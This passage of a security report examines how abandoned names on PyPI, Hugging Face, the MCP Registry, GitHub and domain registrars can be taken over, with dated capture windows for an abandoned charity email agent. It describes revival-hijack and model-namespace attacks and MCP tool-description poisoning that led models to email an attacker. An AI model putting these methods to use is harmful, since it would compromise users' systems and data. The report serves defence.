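Someone who wants an abandoned name must also meet further conditions, which depend on whether they want to continue the project or use its name for a different one:

| Condition | To continue the project | To use the name for a different project |
|---|---|---|
| The project is abandoned | Required | Required |
| The candidate has tried and failed to contact the owner | Required | Required |
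| Publishing under another name is not an acceptable solution | Required | Required |
| The candidate has improved their own copy of the project | Required | Not required |
| The candidate's project already exists and is notable | Not required | Required |
| Download statistics indicate that nobody uses the old package | Not required | Required |
| The administrators have no other reservations | Required | Required |

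The download condition applies only to a different project because someone who continues the old one is supposed to inherit its users. Continuation is therefore more attractive to an attacker. The candidate has to show useful work but not trustworthiness, so a patient attacker could meet that requirement by fixing real bugs for a few months. The administrators would have to notice something suspicious and refuse under the last condition.

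If the developer in the earlier examples made the last release of example-updater on 5 January 2027, five days before dying, the project cannot count as abandoned until January 2028. The last program that installs it goes out of service on 1 December 2027, so the capture window is zero. If the last release was already more than a year old, someone else could successfully request the name on 1 March 2027. With a week for PyPI's first response and six weeks for attempts to reach the developer, they could control the name from about 19 April, a window of 226 days.

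The policy prohibits transferring a name if its owner is reachable and objects. However, the Packaging Workgroup has the final say in disputes and can reassign a project even when not all the requirements are met. The policy does not specify whether that power extends to a reachable owner who objects. The foundation can also transfer a name to settle a claim of trademark or copyright infringement.

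*PEP 772* (Warsaw, Nicholson and Gedam, 2025) proposed that an elected Packaging Council of five members take over the Workgroup's responsibilities, including these powers. Python's leadership accepted the proposal in April 2026, but PyPI's policy page still names the Workgroup.

### The 2017 debate about reusing names

Four days after Langa's first draft, Rose (2017) warned in the mailing-list thread *RFC 2* that existing programs refer to a package by name, so if the name were reused, they could install an unrelated project unless they specified an exact version. Even an exact version number might be ambiguous if both projects numbered their releases the same way. Rose wanted PyPI to refuse reuse while people were still steadily downloading the old package, not counting downloads by known integration systems, which build and test software automatically. That exception would have left out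 some of the programs most likely to install a stranger's package without anyone checking.

Langa (2017) replied in the same thread, little more than an hour later, that the draft already included the condition on download statistics.

Another participant suggested locking the old versions when an owner gave up a name, so that the new owner could not delete them or add files to them. PyPI would also set a minimum version number for the new project, so that, for example, versions below 4.0 would belong to the old project and versions 4.0 and above to the new one. Bussonnier (2017), also in *RFC 2*, asked whether version "epochs" would serve this purpose. An epoch is an optional number at the front of a version that overrides the normal order, so 1!1.0 ranks above 4.0.

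Either idea would have helped keep the two projects' versions apart, but would not have solved Rose's main problem, because a program that requests the newest version would still get the new project.

By the end of November 2017, requests for names were piling up while the policy awaited approval. In *Outstanding questions for PEP 541*, Stufft (2017) settled the remaining points on behalf of PyPI. Stufft accepted a month without use as a guideline but warned against relying on download counts, because mirrors (servers that copy the whole of PyPI) download every package. The policy left out locking old versions, which became a possible later feature. The adopted text requires that nobody appears to use the package, but it includes neither the one-month guideline nor a download threshold.

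PyPI's criterion leaves more to judgement than GitHub's threshold of 100 clones a week. It lets an administrator protect a package that only a few important systems use, if they can tell those systems from mirrors. Outsiders cannot predict whether a name qualifies for protection.

### Old versions under a new owner

PyPI leaves old files available after a transfer unless the new owner deletes them, according to a reply in the forum thread *The fate of artifacts after a PEP 541 transfer?*. The new owner cannot replace these files with different files of the same name, because PyPI has barred the reuse of file names since January 2015, when Stufft (2015) announced the change in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*.

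One version of a package can consist of several files, however. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes how this put users of a package called umap at risk. Its author had published only source code and later deleted the project. Someone else then took the name and uploaded a "wheel", a ready-to-install file, under the same version number. Because pip normally prefers a wheel to source code, even a program that asked for that exact version could have received the new owner's file.

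Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). PyPI made the change to limit the damage from stolen publishing credentials, but it also provides part of the lock proposed in 2017, because a new owner can no longer add files to an old version after a transfer. The rule might not have stopped the attack on umap, because a deleted version no longer has a release date on PyPI and the next owner creates the release again.

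Developers can protect their programs better by recording a hash of each expected file, as Go programs do with go.sum. CERT.at found that the package manager uv also records each file's direct web address in its lock file, which lists the exact packages a project uses. PyPI removes a deleted project from its index but leaves the files on its servers, so uv can still install them. In early 2026, people downloaded umap's last genuine version more than 1,000 times, mostly through uv, although its author had deleted it either about two months before the year began or shortly after it began. The protection ends when someone regenerates the lock file, because uv then looks up the name again and may record a stranger's file.

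### How long requests take

Name requests used to wait months. In the forum thread *Is PEP 541 still the correct solution?*, the foundation's director of infrastructure listed them last among PyPI's support priorities, after malware, outages and account recovery. When Maria became PyPI's first support specialist in July 2024, the queue was a year and four months behind (Maria, 2026, *Dispatch from PyPI Land*). PyPI's review of the year (PyPI, 2025) gives the earlier backlog as nine months and doesn't explain the difference.

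According to both sources, PyPI handled more than 500 name requests in 2025, the queue was up to date by December, and a first response then took about a week. Neither gives the number of requests still open. PyPI's public support tracker had 536 open issues in May 2025, but these also included lost accounts and requests for more storage. If the owner doesn't reply and the administrators use the full six weeks, a decision takes about seven weeks.

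PyPI could count an owner as unreachable even when a requester can find them, because its list of places to look for contact details does not include a repository's change history. One requester in *Is PEP 541 still the correct solution?* found no email address on PyPI but eventually got one from the change history of a GitHub repository, and the owner gladly handed over the name.

The old backlog of requests to take over names delayed honest successors, but it also effectively reserved the names for a year or more. PyPI now answers requests quickly, so it has to rely on its conditions for transferring a name to keep attackers out.

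### Deletion by the owner

None of these conditions applies if the owner deletes the project. PyPI warns the owner that any other user will be able to take the name, and releases the name immediately after the deletion. A few names stay unavailable because PyPI rejects names that look too similar to existing ones, keeps an unpublished list of prohibited names, and routinely blocks the names of projects that its administrators remove as malware. This blocking protects people who still try to install the malware, but PyPI has no such protection for people who still install a harmless package after its owner deletes it.

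Some owners delete a project to free its name for someone else. In *Are the names for deleted projects retained on pypi?*, a developer asked the owner of depl to give up the name, and the owner deleted the project. The developer still could not register it, because PyPI's filter blocked the name as too similar to Depi. An administrator released the name and pointed out that the old owner could have added the developer as an owner instead. That would also have been safer, since without the filter a stranger could have registered depl first.

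*Revival Hijack*, published by the software security company JFrog in 2024, describes a test of how easily a stranger could exploit a package's deletion. The researchers published version 1.0.0 of an empty package, deleted the project, and published version 4.0.0 under the same name from another account. When they checked for updates with pip, it listed 4.0.0 as an ordinary new version and installed it without a warning.

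JFrog then counted about 120,000 removed names that someone could register. It excluded malware and spam and kept projects with more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity, which reduced the count to just over 22,000. A project with almost no users could pass the six-month test, so the lower figure is not a count of packages that people still rely on.

To measure current use, the researchers registered 66 of the names in May 2024, mostly those with the most past downloads. They uploaded empty packages numbered 0.0.0.1, too low for pip to treat as an update to an existing installation. Within three months, people and programs had downloaded these packages almost 200,000 times.

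About 89% of the downloads were of one package, jaydebeapi3. Its owner had deleted it in April 2019, but the Python plugin for IntelliJ IDEA, a popular programming tool, still recommended it. Another package, fluidasserts, had more than 10 million downloads before its deletion but did not reach the top ten, even though the tenth package had only 395 downloads. Past popularity is therefore a poor guide to how many requests a stranger would receive after claiming a package's name, and one leftover reference in a widely used tool can matter much more.

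Downloads by mirrors inflate these figures, but the low version number reduces them. A real attacker would choose a high version number to reach existing installations too. Protsenko later repeated the experiment in *Revival Hijacking*, registering 168 deleted names and recording 32,036 downloads in about a week. Each package stopped its own installation and displayed a link to an explanation. Visits to that page rose eightfold, which is better evidence that people were involved than the earlier experiment had.

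JFrog also found a real attack involving pingdomv3, a package for a website monitoring service. Its owner had published nothing since April 2020. On 27 March 2024 the owner released a version that asked people to stop using the package, and three days later deleted the project. Someone else registered the name almost immediately and uploaded the original code as version 1.0.0. On 12 April the new owner added code that checked whether it was running on Jenkins, a system for building software automatically, and if so downloaded further instructions from a server and ran them. The server returned nothing when JFrog tried it, so the attacker's aim is unknown. PyPI removed the package and prohibited the name.

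### Attempts to restrict deletion

JFrog reported its findings to PyPI in June 2024 and asked it to stop all reuse of names. PyPI's security team replied that it already warned owners about the consequences and prevented anyone from replacing an existing version. It added that users had been discussing a change to the deletion rules since July 2022 without reaching a conclusion.

That discussion, *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?*, began after the owner of the popular package atomicwrites deleted it in response to a new security requirement. The owner immediately registered the name again, but the old versions were gone and other people's software stopped installing.

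*PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed that owners should be able to delete a file only within 72 hours of uploading it. After that they could only "yank" a release, which hides it from new users but leaves it available to programs that ask for that exact version. An owner could delete a whole project only if every file in it could still be deleted. The proposal was mainly meant to stop deletions from breaking other people's software, but it would also have prevented strangers from claiming the name of almost every established project. Owners could still delete pre-release versions at any time, so projects that publish only test builds, such as the nightly packages on JFrog's list, might have remained exposed.

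The proposal rejected a download threshold because an essential but specialised package may have few downloads. It also rejected npm's approach of considering which other packages depend on the one an owner wants to delete.

npm introduced its limits after an owner deleted a widely used package in 2016 and broke a great deal of other software, as Jia (2017), in *Policy for deleting packages, releases, and artifacts*, recounts. Woodruff and Challande describe npm's criteria as similar to their own, with the additional condition that no other package known to npm may depend on the project. An owner therefore cannot release the name of a package that others on npm still use, although a company's private scripts do not count as dependents. The condition also lets outsiders prevent deletions. In December 2023 a package called "everything" depended on every public npm package, which stopped the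 owners from deleting them. PyPI could not easily copy the rule, because working out what a Python package depends on sometimes requires running its code.

Woodruff and Challande withdrew their proposal, PEP 763, in September 2025 after concluding that PyPI should set its own deletion policy rather than have a PEP set it. The proposal was also complicated by storage limits, since some projects delete old files to stay within them, as discussed in the forum thread *PEP 763*.

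JFrog's request avoids the storage problem because PyPI could let owners delete every file and still block others from registering the name. An honest newcomer could then apply for it under PEP 541, which already has a test for whether anyone still uses an old package. Administrators would have more work only when somebody applied for a deleted name.

CERT.at reported in March 2026 that there was still no decision, and PyPI had announced no change on its blog by early December. Any other user can therefore claim a deleted project's name immediately, unless one of the exceptions applies. Owners who want to stop work on a project can archive it instead, an option PyPI added in 2025. The files stay available, the project page shows a notice that the project is unmaintained, and the owner keeps the name.

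If programs continue to install the developer's package until 1 December 2027, the possibilities are:

| What happens | When someone else can control the name | Capture window |
|---|---|---|
| A relative with access to the account deletes the project on 1 March | 1 March | 275 days |
| Someone applies on 1 March to continue it, and the last release is over a year old | About 19 April, if PyPI approves | 226 days |
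| Someone applies on 1 March to continue it, and the last release was on 5 January 2027 | Not before January 2028 | Zero |
| Someone applies to use the name for a different project | Not while PyPI can see that people use the package | Zero |
| A relative archives the project, and nobody applies for it | Never | Zero |

### Accounts with expired email domains

A stranger who takes over the owner's account can claim a package without following the transfer rules or waiting for the package to be deleted. TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks* reports that in 2022 someone took over the account of the ctx package's owner by buying the expired domain of the owner's email address, then used the package to distribute malware.

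PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes a defence introduced in June 2025, which uses a service called Domainr to check the status of users' email domains. If a domain has entered the redemption period, PyPI marks the addresses there as unverified and stops sending password resets to them. It marked more than 1,800 addresses as unverified between early June and mid-August.

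PyPI chose to check each domain every 30 days, the same length as the redemption period, so at least one check should fall within it. The developer's domain enters redemption on 15 April 2027 and becomes available on 20 May. In the worst case, PyPI checks it on 14 April, the day before redemption begins, and again on 14 May, when it is still in redemption and six days from becoming available. PyPI also mentions daily checks, which probably means that it checks a different group of domains each day.

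The defence fails if the registrar auctions the developer's domain in late March, because the domain then never enters the redemption period. PyPI does not detect transfers of unexpired domains, because it assumes both parties agreed to them, and an outside observer may be unable to distinguish a sale before deletion from such a transfer. Domains under country-code endings with a shorter redemption period, or none, could also get a new owner between two checks.

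Two-factor authentication also protects accounts that have been active since 1 January 2024. Accounts abandoned before then may have only a password, so they most need the domain check. Even with two-factor authentication, a stranger could ask PyPI to recover the account. PyPI may then request proof through the owner's accounts on other services, which the stranger may also control if those accounts use the same email address.

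An expired domain can also let a stranger approve a transfer request. The addresses in a package's "Author" field and documentation may use the same domain as the account's address. If administrators write to them after a stranger has bought the domain, the stranger could reply as the owner and agree to hand over the project. The retention policy does not include a check for whether the domain has changed owners, although an unverified address on the account should make administrators suspicious.

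## Model names at Hugging Face and server names in the MCP Registry

Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, includes the owner's account name in every model's name, as GitHub does with repositories. Unlike GitHub, it doesn't seem to reserve the names of deleted accounts or retire the names of popular models. The MCP Registry, a public list of tools for AI agents, bases its server names on GitHub usernames and internet domains, so a stranger who gets a username or domain can probably publish under the server names based on it.

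Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository that contains the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its settings and sometimes program code. The model's name has the form Author/ModelName, so if the developer in the earlier examples has an account called exampledev and shares a model called triage, its name is exampledev/triage. A program can load the model with one line of code that gives only this name, and by default it gets the latest version.

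*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and recreate its models with different contents. Both researchers work at Unit 42, which later ran the tests on cloud buckets. A replacement model might give wrong answers and can carry code that runs on the machine that loads it.

### Deleted and transferred models

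When an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, its models disappear and requests for them return a 404 ("not found") error. Programs that need one of these models stop working, which gives their operators a reason to look for a replacement.

An owner can also transfer a model to another account, for example after a company takeover. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, using the code 307. The redirect works in web browsers and the usual programming libraries, so nobody has to change any code. Renaming a model has the same effect, according to a reply to Wang in *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum.

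If the owner deletes the old account after moving its models, the redirects continue to work, but anyone can register the account name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that a redirect ends once the new account holder uploads a model with the old name. Programs that use the old name then load the stranger's model, without an error at any point.

Suppose programs request exampledev/triage until 1 December 2027. Saraf and Balassiano mention no waiting period after a deletion, so the table assumes there is none:

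| What a relative does on 1 March 2027 | What programs get before a stranger acts | Capture window |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the account | An error (404) | 275 days |
| Moves the model to an organisation and deletes the account | The real model, through a redirect (307) | 275 days |
| Moves the model and keeps the account | The real model, through a redirect (307) | Zero |
| Nothing | The real model | Zero |

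The first two windows are equally long, but only the first comes with a warning. Someone can still catch the second problem in time by noticing that the redirect leads to a different author and that the old author's page no longer exists.

### Tests at Google and Microsoft

Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry are cloud services for building and running AI systems. Both offer a catalogue of models, many of them from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found models in both catalogues whose authors' Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. Google's catalogue still marked such models with a green tick, meaning Google had verified that they would run on Vertex AI.

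The researchers took over one abandoned name for each service, deployed their own model through the catalogue, and gained access to the environment where it ran. On Vertex AI, that environment was a container with limited reach. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the endpoint (the service that answers requests to the model), which an attacker could use as an initial entry point into a customer's systems. They removed the harmful code after each demonstration.

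A customer could therefore receive a stranger's model without visiting Hugging Face. Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, also listed models with abandoned names. The researchers found thousands of GitHub projects, some of them well known, that referred to such models. Some of the names were defaults, which a program uses when its operator doesn't choose a model, so the operator may not know the program depends on them.

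Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them to Vertex AI. Deployments from Google's catalogue should therefore be exposed for about a day at most after an author disappears, even if the name stays free on Hugging Face for longer.

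That estimate depends on how the scan works, which Google has not explained in detail. If it checks only whether the author exists, it would miss a stranger who registers the name before the next scan. One who registered it after that scan might make the model look normal again. Google could prevent both by recording who owned each model when it first approved it. The scan also doesn't protect programs that download directly from Hugging Face.

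Microsoft and Hugging Face also received the findings. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports a change only at Google, and SC Media does not mention a response from Microsoft or Hugging Face either. Saraf and Balassiano wrote that they had discussed the problem with all the companies and that the risk remained.

### Hugging Face's rule today

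Hugging Face's documentation does not show whether the company has changed its practice since September 2025. *Repository Settings* explains how to rename and transfer models but not what happens to the name of a deleted account. Before leaving, an owner can move a model to an organisation where they have permission to add files, but they need help from Hugging Face staff to transfer it directly to another person's account.

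Replies on the company's forum suggest that names become free quickly. In *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, a staff member deleted accounts for people who had misnamed them, and told one to "feel free to start over". In another thread, MaxwellMeyer wanted to create an organisation under a name that a personal account already held, but had used up the one name change the site allowed. A staff member changed the username to free the name for the organisation. The threads don't mention a waiting period, but they also don't show a stranger taking a name.

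Hugging Face's staff can also reassign a name that an account still holds. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, asked whether the "debian" account on the site belonged to the Debian project, which produces a free operating system. After contacting Hugging Face, Kastner set up a temporary organisation called DebianOrg. Later that month Kastner reported that the company had transferred "debian" to the project. The transfer was discretionary, and Kastner's messages do not mention written criteria like PyPI's.

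After the transfer, Hugging Face automatically added a user with a debian.org email address to the organisation. This is convenient for a large project, but it also makes the organisation's membership depend on who controls the domain. If an organisation's domain lapsed, the next registrant could set up an email address there and perhaps join the organisation in the same way. The potential harm would depend on the permissions new members receive.

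On this evidence, owners should assume anyone can claim a deleted account's name immediately. Keeping the account, even with no models in it, is safer than deleting it.

### Pinning a model to a commit

A program can avoid a stranger's replacement by requesting a model by its commit ID, as on GitHub. This is called pinning. An example in Hugging Face's documentation downloads a settings file from a pinned version of a Google model:

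```
hf_hub_download(
    repo_id="google/pegasus-xsum",
    filename="config.json",
    revision="4d33b01d79672f27f001f6abade33f22d993b151"
)
```

The program has to give the full 40-character ID, because Hugging Face does not accept the 7-character short form that developers often use. The revision can also be a label such as v1.0, but a label does not protect against a new owner.

A pinned reference should keep working after a transfer, because the model's history moves with it. If the owner deletes the model, the request fails. If a stranger then takes the name, the request either still fails or returns the original files, as with a pinned GitHub commit. SC Media reports that a program that uses a pinned reference fetches only the trusted version, even if the name gets a new owner.

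The capture window for a program that pins a model to a specific commit is effectively zero, as long as the developer chose that commit while the original owner still controlled the model. Someone who pins a commit after a takeover may pin the new owner's version. Pinning also doesn't keep a deleted model available.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that operators of important systems check a model and then keep their own copy. The program can then keep running after the original disappears. However, a copy in an S3 bucket with an ordinary name is exposed in the same way if someone later deletes the bucket. A copy on the machine that runs the program avoids this problem.

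### How agents find their tools

An AI agent often depends on other people's tools as well as a model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, connects the model to these tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as searching a database or sending an email, and describes each in ordinary language. The application that runs the agent passes these descriptions to the model, which chooses a tool and supplies the inputs. The application then runs the tool and gives the model the result.

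Some MCP servers run on the user's own machine, usually from a downloaded package. Others run elsewhere, and the application reaches them at a web address. Either kind can change its descriptions, and an application typically rereads them when it restarts.

A stranger who takes over a server can use its tool descriptions to do harm without putting malicious code on the user's machine. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* reports tests in which a misleading tool description made language models send an email to an attacker's address instead of the intended one. The user saw only a confirmation that the email had gone out. The method worked in most tests on three of the four applications, while the fourth, Claude Desktop, blocked some attempts. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

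By default, the applications ask the user to approve each use of a tool, but users can turn this off. An agent that works unattended usually needs approval turned off, so nobody sees a changed email address before the message is sent.

### What a server name depends on

The MCP Registry is the official list of public MCP servers, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and others. Its launch notes set a target date of 8 September 2025 for a preview (MCP Registry, 2025), and the documentation still describes the service as a preview. According to its introduction, the registry stores information about servers but not their code. Each entry contains the server's name, instructions for running it, and either its package name on a registry such as npm or PyPI or, for a remote server, its web address.

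Applications are not supposed to use the registry directly. Marketplaces copy its entries, perhaps once an hour, and may add their own reviews or checks before users see the entries.

According to the MCP Registry's authentication guide, a publisher must log in with the GitHub account alice to publish io.github.alice/weather-server. Only an owner of an organisation can publish under its name, since ordinary members could otherwise overwrite its entries.

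To use a name such as com.example/server, a publisher must control example.com. The publisher creates a cryptographic key pair and puts the public key in a DNS record for the domain or in a file on its website. To sign in, the publisher makes a signature with the private key, and the registry checks it against the public key.

These names look owner-bound, but a GitHub username or a domain, unlike an AWS account number, can pass to someone else. A server name therefore inherits the reuse rule of the username or domain it contains. If programs use the server until 1 December 2027, the possibilities are:

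| What happens on 1 March 2027 | When a stranger could publish under the server name | Capture window |
|---|---|---|
| The domain expires and follows the usual schedule | 20 May | 195 days |
| Someone deletes the GitHub account | 30 May | 185 days |
| Someone renames the GitHub account | 1 March | 275 days |
| The GitHub account and its name stay as they are | Never | Zero |

The second row follows because GitHub reserves a deleted username for 90 days. For the third, GitHub's *Deleting an organization account* advises owners to rename an organisation instead of deleting it if they want to free its name immediately.

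GitHub's retirement of popular repository names probably doesn't protect names in the MCP Registry, because a stranger can still claim the abandoned username alice. The registry requires only proof of control over the username and doesn't inspect the publisher's code, so the stranger should be able to publish io.github.alice/weather-server with a package stored elsewhere.

Renaming an account can also prevent its honest owner from updating a server. If Alice renames her account from alice to alice-labs, her login matches names beginning with io.github.alice-labs and no longer matches the server's old name. She can publish the server again under a new name, but the registry's staff cannot rename the old entry for her. The MCP Registry's *Admin operations* allows them to edit everything except the server's name. The next person to register alice would probably be the only one who could publish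 an update under the old name.

### Whether the registry checks ownership again

According to the launch notes, the registry checks who owns a name "when publishing". The current authentication guide describes a check at login and mentions no later one. An entry can therefore remain in the registry after its publisher loses the domain.

An early FAQ from the MCP Registry described a stricter system, with daily checks of domains "to catch domain transfers" and of GitHub repositories by their permanent ID numbers. If a domain check failed, the registry would block new versions and attach warnings to the old ones. The current FAQ omits all of this, so it is unclear whether the registry ever carried out these checks.

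Daily checks would help while nobody controls the domain. If the developer's registrar interrupts the DNS on 7 April, the public key disappears too, and a warning could appear the next day, six weeks before a stranger could register the name. But once the stranger adds a new key, a check that only looks for a valid key would succeed again. To detect the change of owner, the registry would have to store the old key and flag any replacement. It would also need a procedure for honest publishers who had lost their private keys.

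### A lapsed domain in the registry

Suppose the developer published com.example/updater in 2026. Version 1.0.0 tells agents to connect to a remote server at mcp.example.com. The domain expires on 1 March 2027, and a stranger registers it on 4 June. The table separates what the sources document from what has to be inferred:

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer proves control of example.com and publishes version 1.0.0. | The whole step | Nothing |
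| 2. The domain lapses, and anyone can register it from 20 May. | The stages set by ICANN's rules | The exact date, which depends on the registrar |
| 3. Version 1.0.0 stays in the registry. | Publishers cannot change a published version | The registry does not notice the lapse and hide the entry |
| 4. The stranger buys the domain and sets up a server at mcp.example.com. | A new owner controls the domain's DNS | Agents that already use this address connect to the stranger |
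| 5. The stranger adds a new public key to the domain and logs in to the registry. | How a domain owner logs in | The registry accepts the new owner without comparing keys |
| 6. The stranger publishes version 1.0.1 of com.example/updater. | A domain owner can publish new versions under its names | The registry allows this when someone else published the earlier ones |
| 7. Marketplaces copy version 1.0.1, and agents start to use it. | The registry expects marketplaces to check regularly for new entries | A particular marketplace or agent accepts the update |

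The fifth step is the most important inference, and the guide supports it well. According to the guide, publishers can replace their keys, and the registry tries every valid key currently published at the domain. The guide doesn't require the previous key or the date on which the publisher acquired the domain. A new owner therefore looks the same as an old owner who has changed keys.

By then, the stranger may not need the registry, because the fourth step already redirects every agent that connects to mcp.example.com, including agents whose operators found the address elsewhere. Nobody can alter a published version in the registry, which helps prevent tampering but here preserves an address that now leads to the stranger's server.

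Publishing a new version matters more if the original entry pointed to a package instead of an address. Suppose version 1.0.0 refers to a container image in someone else's account. The stranger cannot change that image but can publish version 1.0.1, which points to a new one. MCP Registry's *Package types* explains that the registry checks whether an image carries a label matching the server's name. This prevents people from listing other people's images under their own server names, but it doesn't stop the stranger from putting the label com.example/updater on their own image.

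An agent that requests version 1.0.0 of the package would keep getting the old image, as long as no one else claimed the image's own name, but one that accepts the latest version from a marketplace could switch to the stranger's version.

### What the status "deleted" preserves

The MCP Registry does little to remove abandoned entries. Its moderation policy allows maintainers to remove servers that do not work, along with malware, spam and illegal content, but it also warns users to assume little or no moderation. A remote server that stops working when its domain lapses would qualify for removal, but someone would have to notice and report it before a stranger registered the domain.

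When the maintainers remove a server, they set its status to "deleted", but its information remains available through the registry's API. Marketplaces may then drop the server from their own lists. The maintainers overwrite or erase the information only in extreme cases, such as unlawful text. The status warns marketplaces, but it does not disconnect an agent that already has the server's address in its settings.

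The documentation does not describe "deleted" as a permanent bar on the name. A code change proposed by stationeros (2026) treats the status as reversible and checks again for conflicting web addresses when someone restores a server. It would also let another server list an address that a deleted one had used. That would help an honest publisher relist the same service under a new name, but it would also let other publishers list the address.

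MCP Registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that publishers could not delete a server and pointed to a discussion about adding the option. That answer may be out of date, because the proposal from stationeros, which covers changes to a server's status, dates from April 2026. In any case, a dying developer's relatives would do more good by renewing the domain than by removing the entry.

mctx, a company that hosts MCP servers, has a stricter rule. It gives each server a web address based on a short name. According to its *Slug Reservation & Cooling-Off Period*, only the account that deleted a server can ever reuse the name, and that account must wait seven days. The company explains that users' applications may still contain the old address. The rule also prevents an owner from transferring the name to another user, so a successor without access to the original account would have to use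 a different name.

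## The rules applied to one abandoned AI agent

An AI agent can depend on names from several of these providers at once. Suppose a volunteer builds an agent that sorts a small charity's email and drafts replies. It runs on a computer in the charity's office, but the volunteer's personal accounts hold everything it fetches from elsewhere. The volunteer vanishes on 1 January 2027. The computer stays on, and every night the agent uses seven names:

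- a .com domain, where it reads its instructions and whose registration expires on 1 March
- an S3 bucket in the global namespace, which holds templates for replies
- an azurewebsites.net hostname, where a web application looks up case numbers
- a GitHub repository of scripts, which it clones once a night, or seven times a week
- a PyPI package, whose last release was on 1 June 2026
- a Hugging Face model, which runs on the office computer
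- an MCP server for sending email, listed under a name based on the domain

The agent accepts the latest version of everything and never checks who owns a name. The volunteer's accounts all use a contact address at a large email provider. The charity switches the agent off on 1 December 2027, the end date used in the earlier examples.

### Every account left dormant

Suppose the volunteer's bank card stops working in January and nobody logs in to any of the accounts. In the table, "protection" means the period when only the former owner can recover the name.

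| Name | Event that releases it | Earliest release | End of protection | Capture window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com domain | The registrar deletes it after expiry | 5 April | 31 March | Up to 240 days |
| MCP server name | The domain's release | 5 April | Same as the domain | Up to 240 days |
| S3 bucket | Probably the permanent closure of the unpaid account | Not stated | 60 or 90 days after AWS closes the account | Unknown |
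| Azure hostname | Probably the deletion of the unpaid subscription | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
| PyPI package | PyPI approves a transfer | About 20 July | On approval | Up to 134 days |
| GitHub repository | None | Never | Does not end | Zero |
| Hugging Face model | None known | Not stated | Not stated | Probably zero |

The domain's release date is based on the registrar deleting the name on the day it expires, which ICANN permits. On the usual schedule, the name would become free on 20 May.

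A sale by the registrar falls between those dates. At GoDaddy, an auction opens 26 days after expiry and the winner becomes the registrant on day 43, which is 13 April. The volunteer's family could renew the name until 30 March even if someone had bid on it, and after that only if nobody had. Under the slightly stricter terms quoted on the domain traders' forum, any bid from day 26 blocked a renewal.

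According to GoDaddy's *Standard domain expiration timeline*, the company also parks an expired domain after five days, which stops the domain's website and email. The agent would lose its instructions on 6 March and go more than five weeks without them before a buyer could supply new ones. So a sale at GoDaddy involves an outage, even though ICANN's policy may not require one.

The dates for the two cloud names are harder to work out. Even if AWS suspended the account on 1 January, it would permanently close it on 1 April at the earliest, and the bucket's name might not become free then.

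Microsoft permanently deletes a disabled Azure subscription after 1 to 90 days, depending on its type, according to its *Azure subscription states*. The Chinese edition of Microsoft's *Resolve a past-due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription* states that Microsoft deletes a non-payer's data 90 days after service ends. The hostname's cooldown might start at that point, but Microsoft describes the cooldown only for an application that someone deletes, not for one that disappears along with its subscription.

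Someone could apply for the PyPI package on 1 June 2027, a year after its last release, and might receive it seven weeks later.

Once the agent is abandoned, the domain and the server name become available to others on a fairly predictable schedule. The bucket and the Azure hostname probably do too, but nobody outside the companies can calculate when. The package can be transferred only if PyPI agrees. The repository and the model should stay with their original owner.

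Those last two are safer because the volunteer's email address is at a large provider. If the address had been at the agent's own domain, whoever bought the domain in April could have tried to reset the passwords of the GitHub and Hugging Face accounts too.

### Everything deleted on the way out

Now suppose the volunteer is conscientious and spends 1 January deleting every resource and closing every account, but forgets about the office computer.

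| Name | Event that releases it | Earliest release | End of protection | Capture window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI package | Deletion of the project | 1 January | None | 334 days |
| Hugging Face model | Deletion of the account | Not stated | Not stated | 334 days if there is no waiting period |
| S3 bucket | Deletion of the bucket | 1 to 4 January | None | 331 to 334 days |
| Azure hostname | Deletion of the application | Not stated | Not stated | 154 to 327 days on the forum's figures |
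| .com domain | Deletion of the registration | 5 February | 31 January | 299 days |
| MCP server name | The domain's release | 5 February | Same as the domain | 299 days |
| GitHub repository | Deletion of the account | 1 April | 1 April | 244 days |

Deletion exposes all seven names, while neglect exposes four, or five if PyPI approves a transfer. Deletion also exposes them sooner. By the end of March, a stranger could have claimed the package, the bucket, the domain, the server name and probably the model, and a day later the repository. If the accounts had been neglected instead, no names would have been available by then, except possibly the Azure hostname.

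The date of the first capture matters more than the number of names captured, because any one of several names would be enough. Whoever controls the domain writes the agent's instructions, and whoever controls the package can run code on the office computer. Someone else can claim the package name on the first day after a deletion, but if the names are only neglected, the first one with a known release date becomes available three months later.

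One advantage of deletion is that the agent breaks immediately. If its drafts stop appearing on 2 January, someone at the charity may switch it off within a week, long before a stranger could get the domain or the repository. If the agent were merely neglected, that person would have no reason to look at it until March. But even a week leaves time for a stranger to capture the package. The failure may also be harder to notice in an agent than in a simple script, because the agent might keep drafting replies without the missing templates.

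A more careful volunteer would stop the agent first. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that companies treat a departing agent much like a departing employee. It distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity, because a revoked identity may still be registered and other systems may still trust it. The agent's identifier should be removed from every access list, and its resources should be reassigned or shut down.

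That is good advice for passwords and permissions, because removing an agent from an access list ends its access. But handing over a name is much safer than retiring it, because deleting the agent's bucket lets anyone claim the bucket's name.

The volunteer could also delete the contents and keep the names. On GitHub and Hugging Face, keeping the account is enough, but on PyPI and S3 the volunteer would have to keep the project or bucket itself. Going by GitHub's published wording, if the volunteer closed the GitHub account anyway, cloning the repository 101 times in the week before should permanently retire its name.

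### An agent that pays its own renewals

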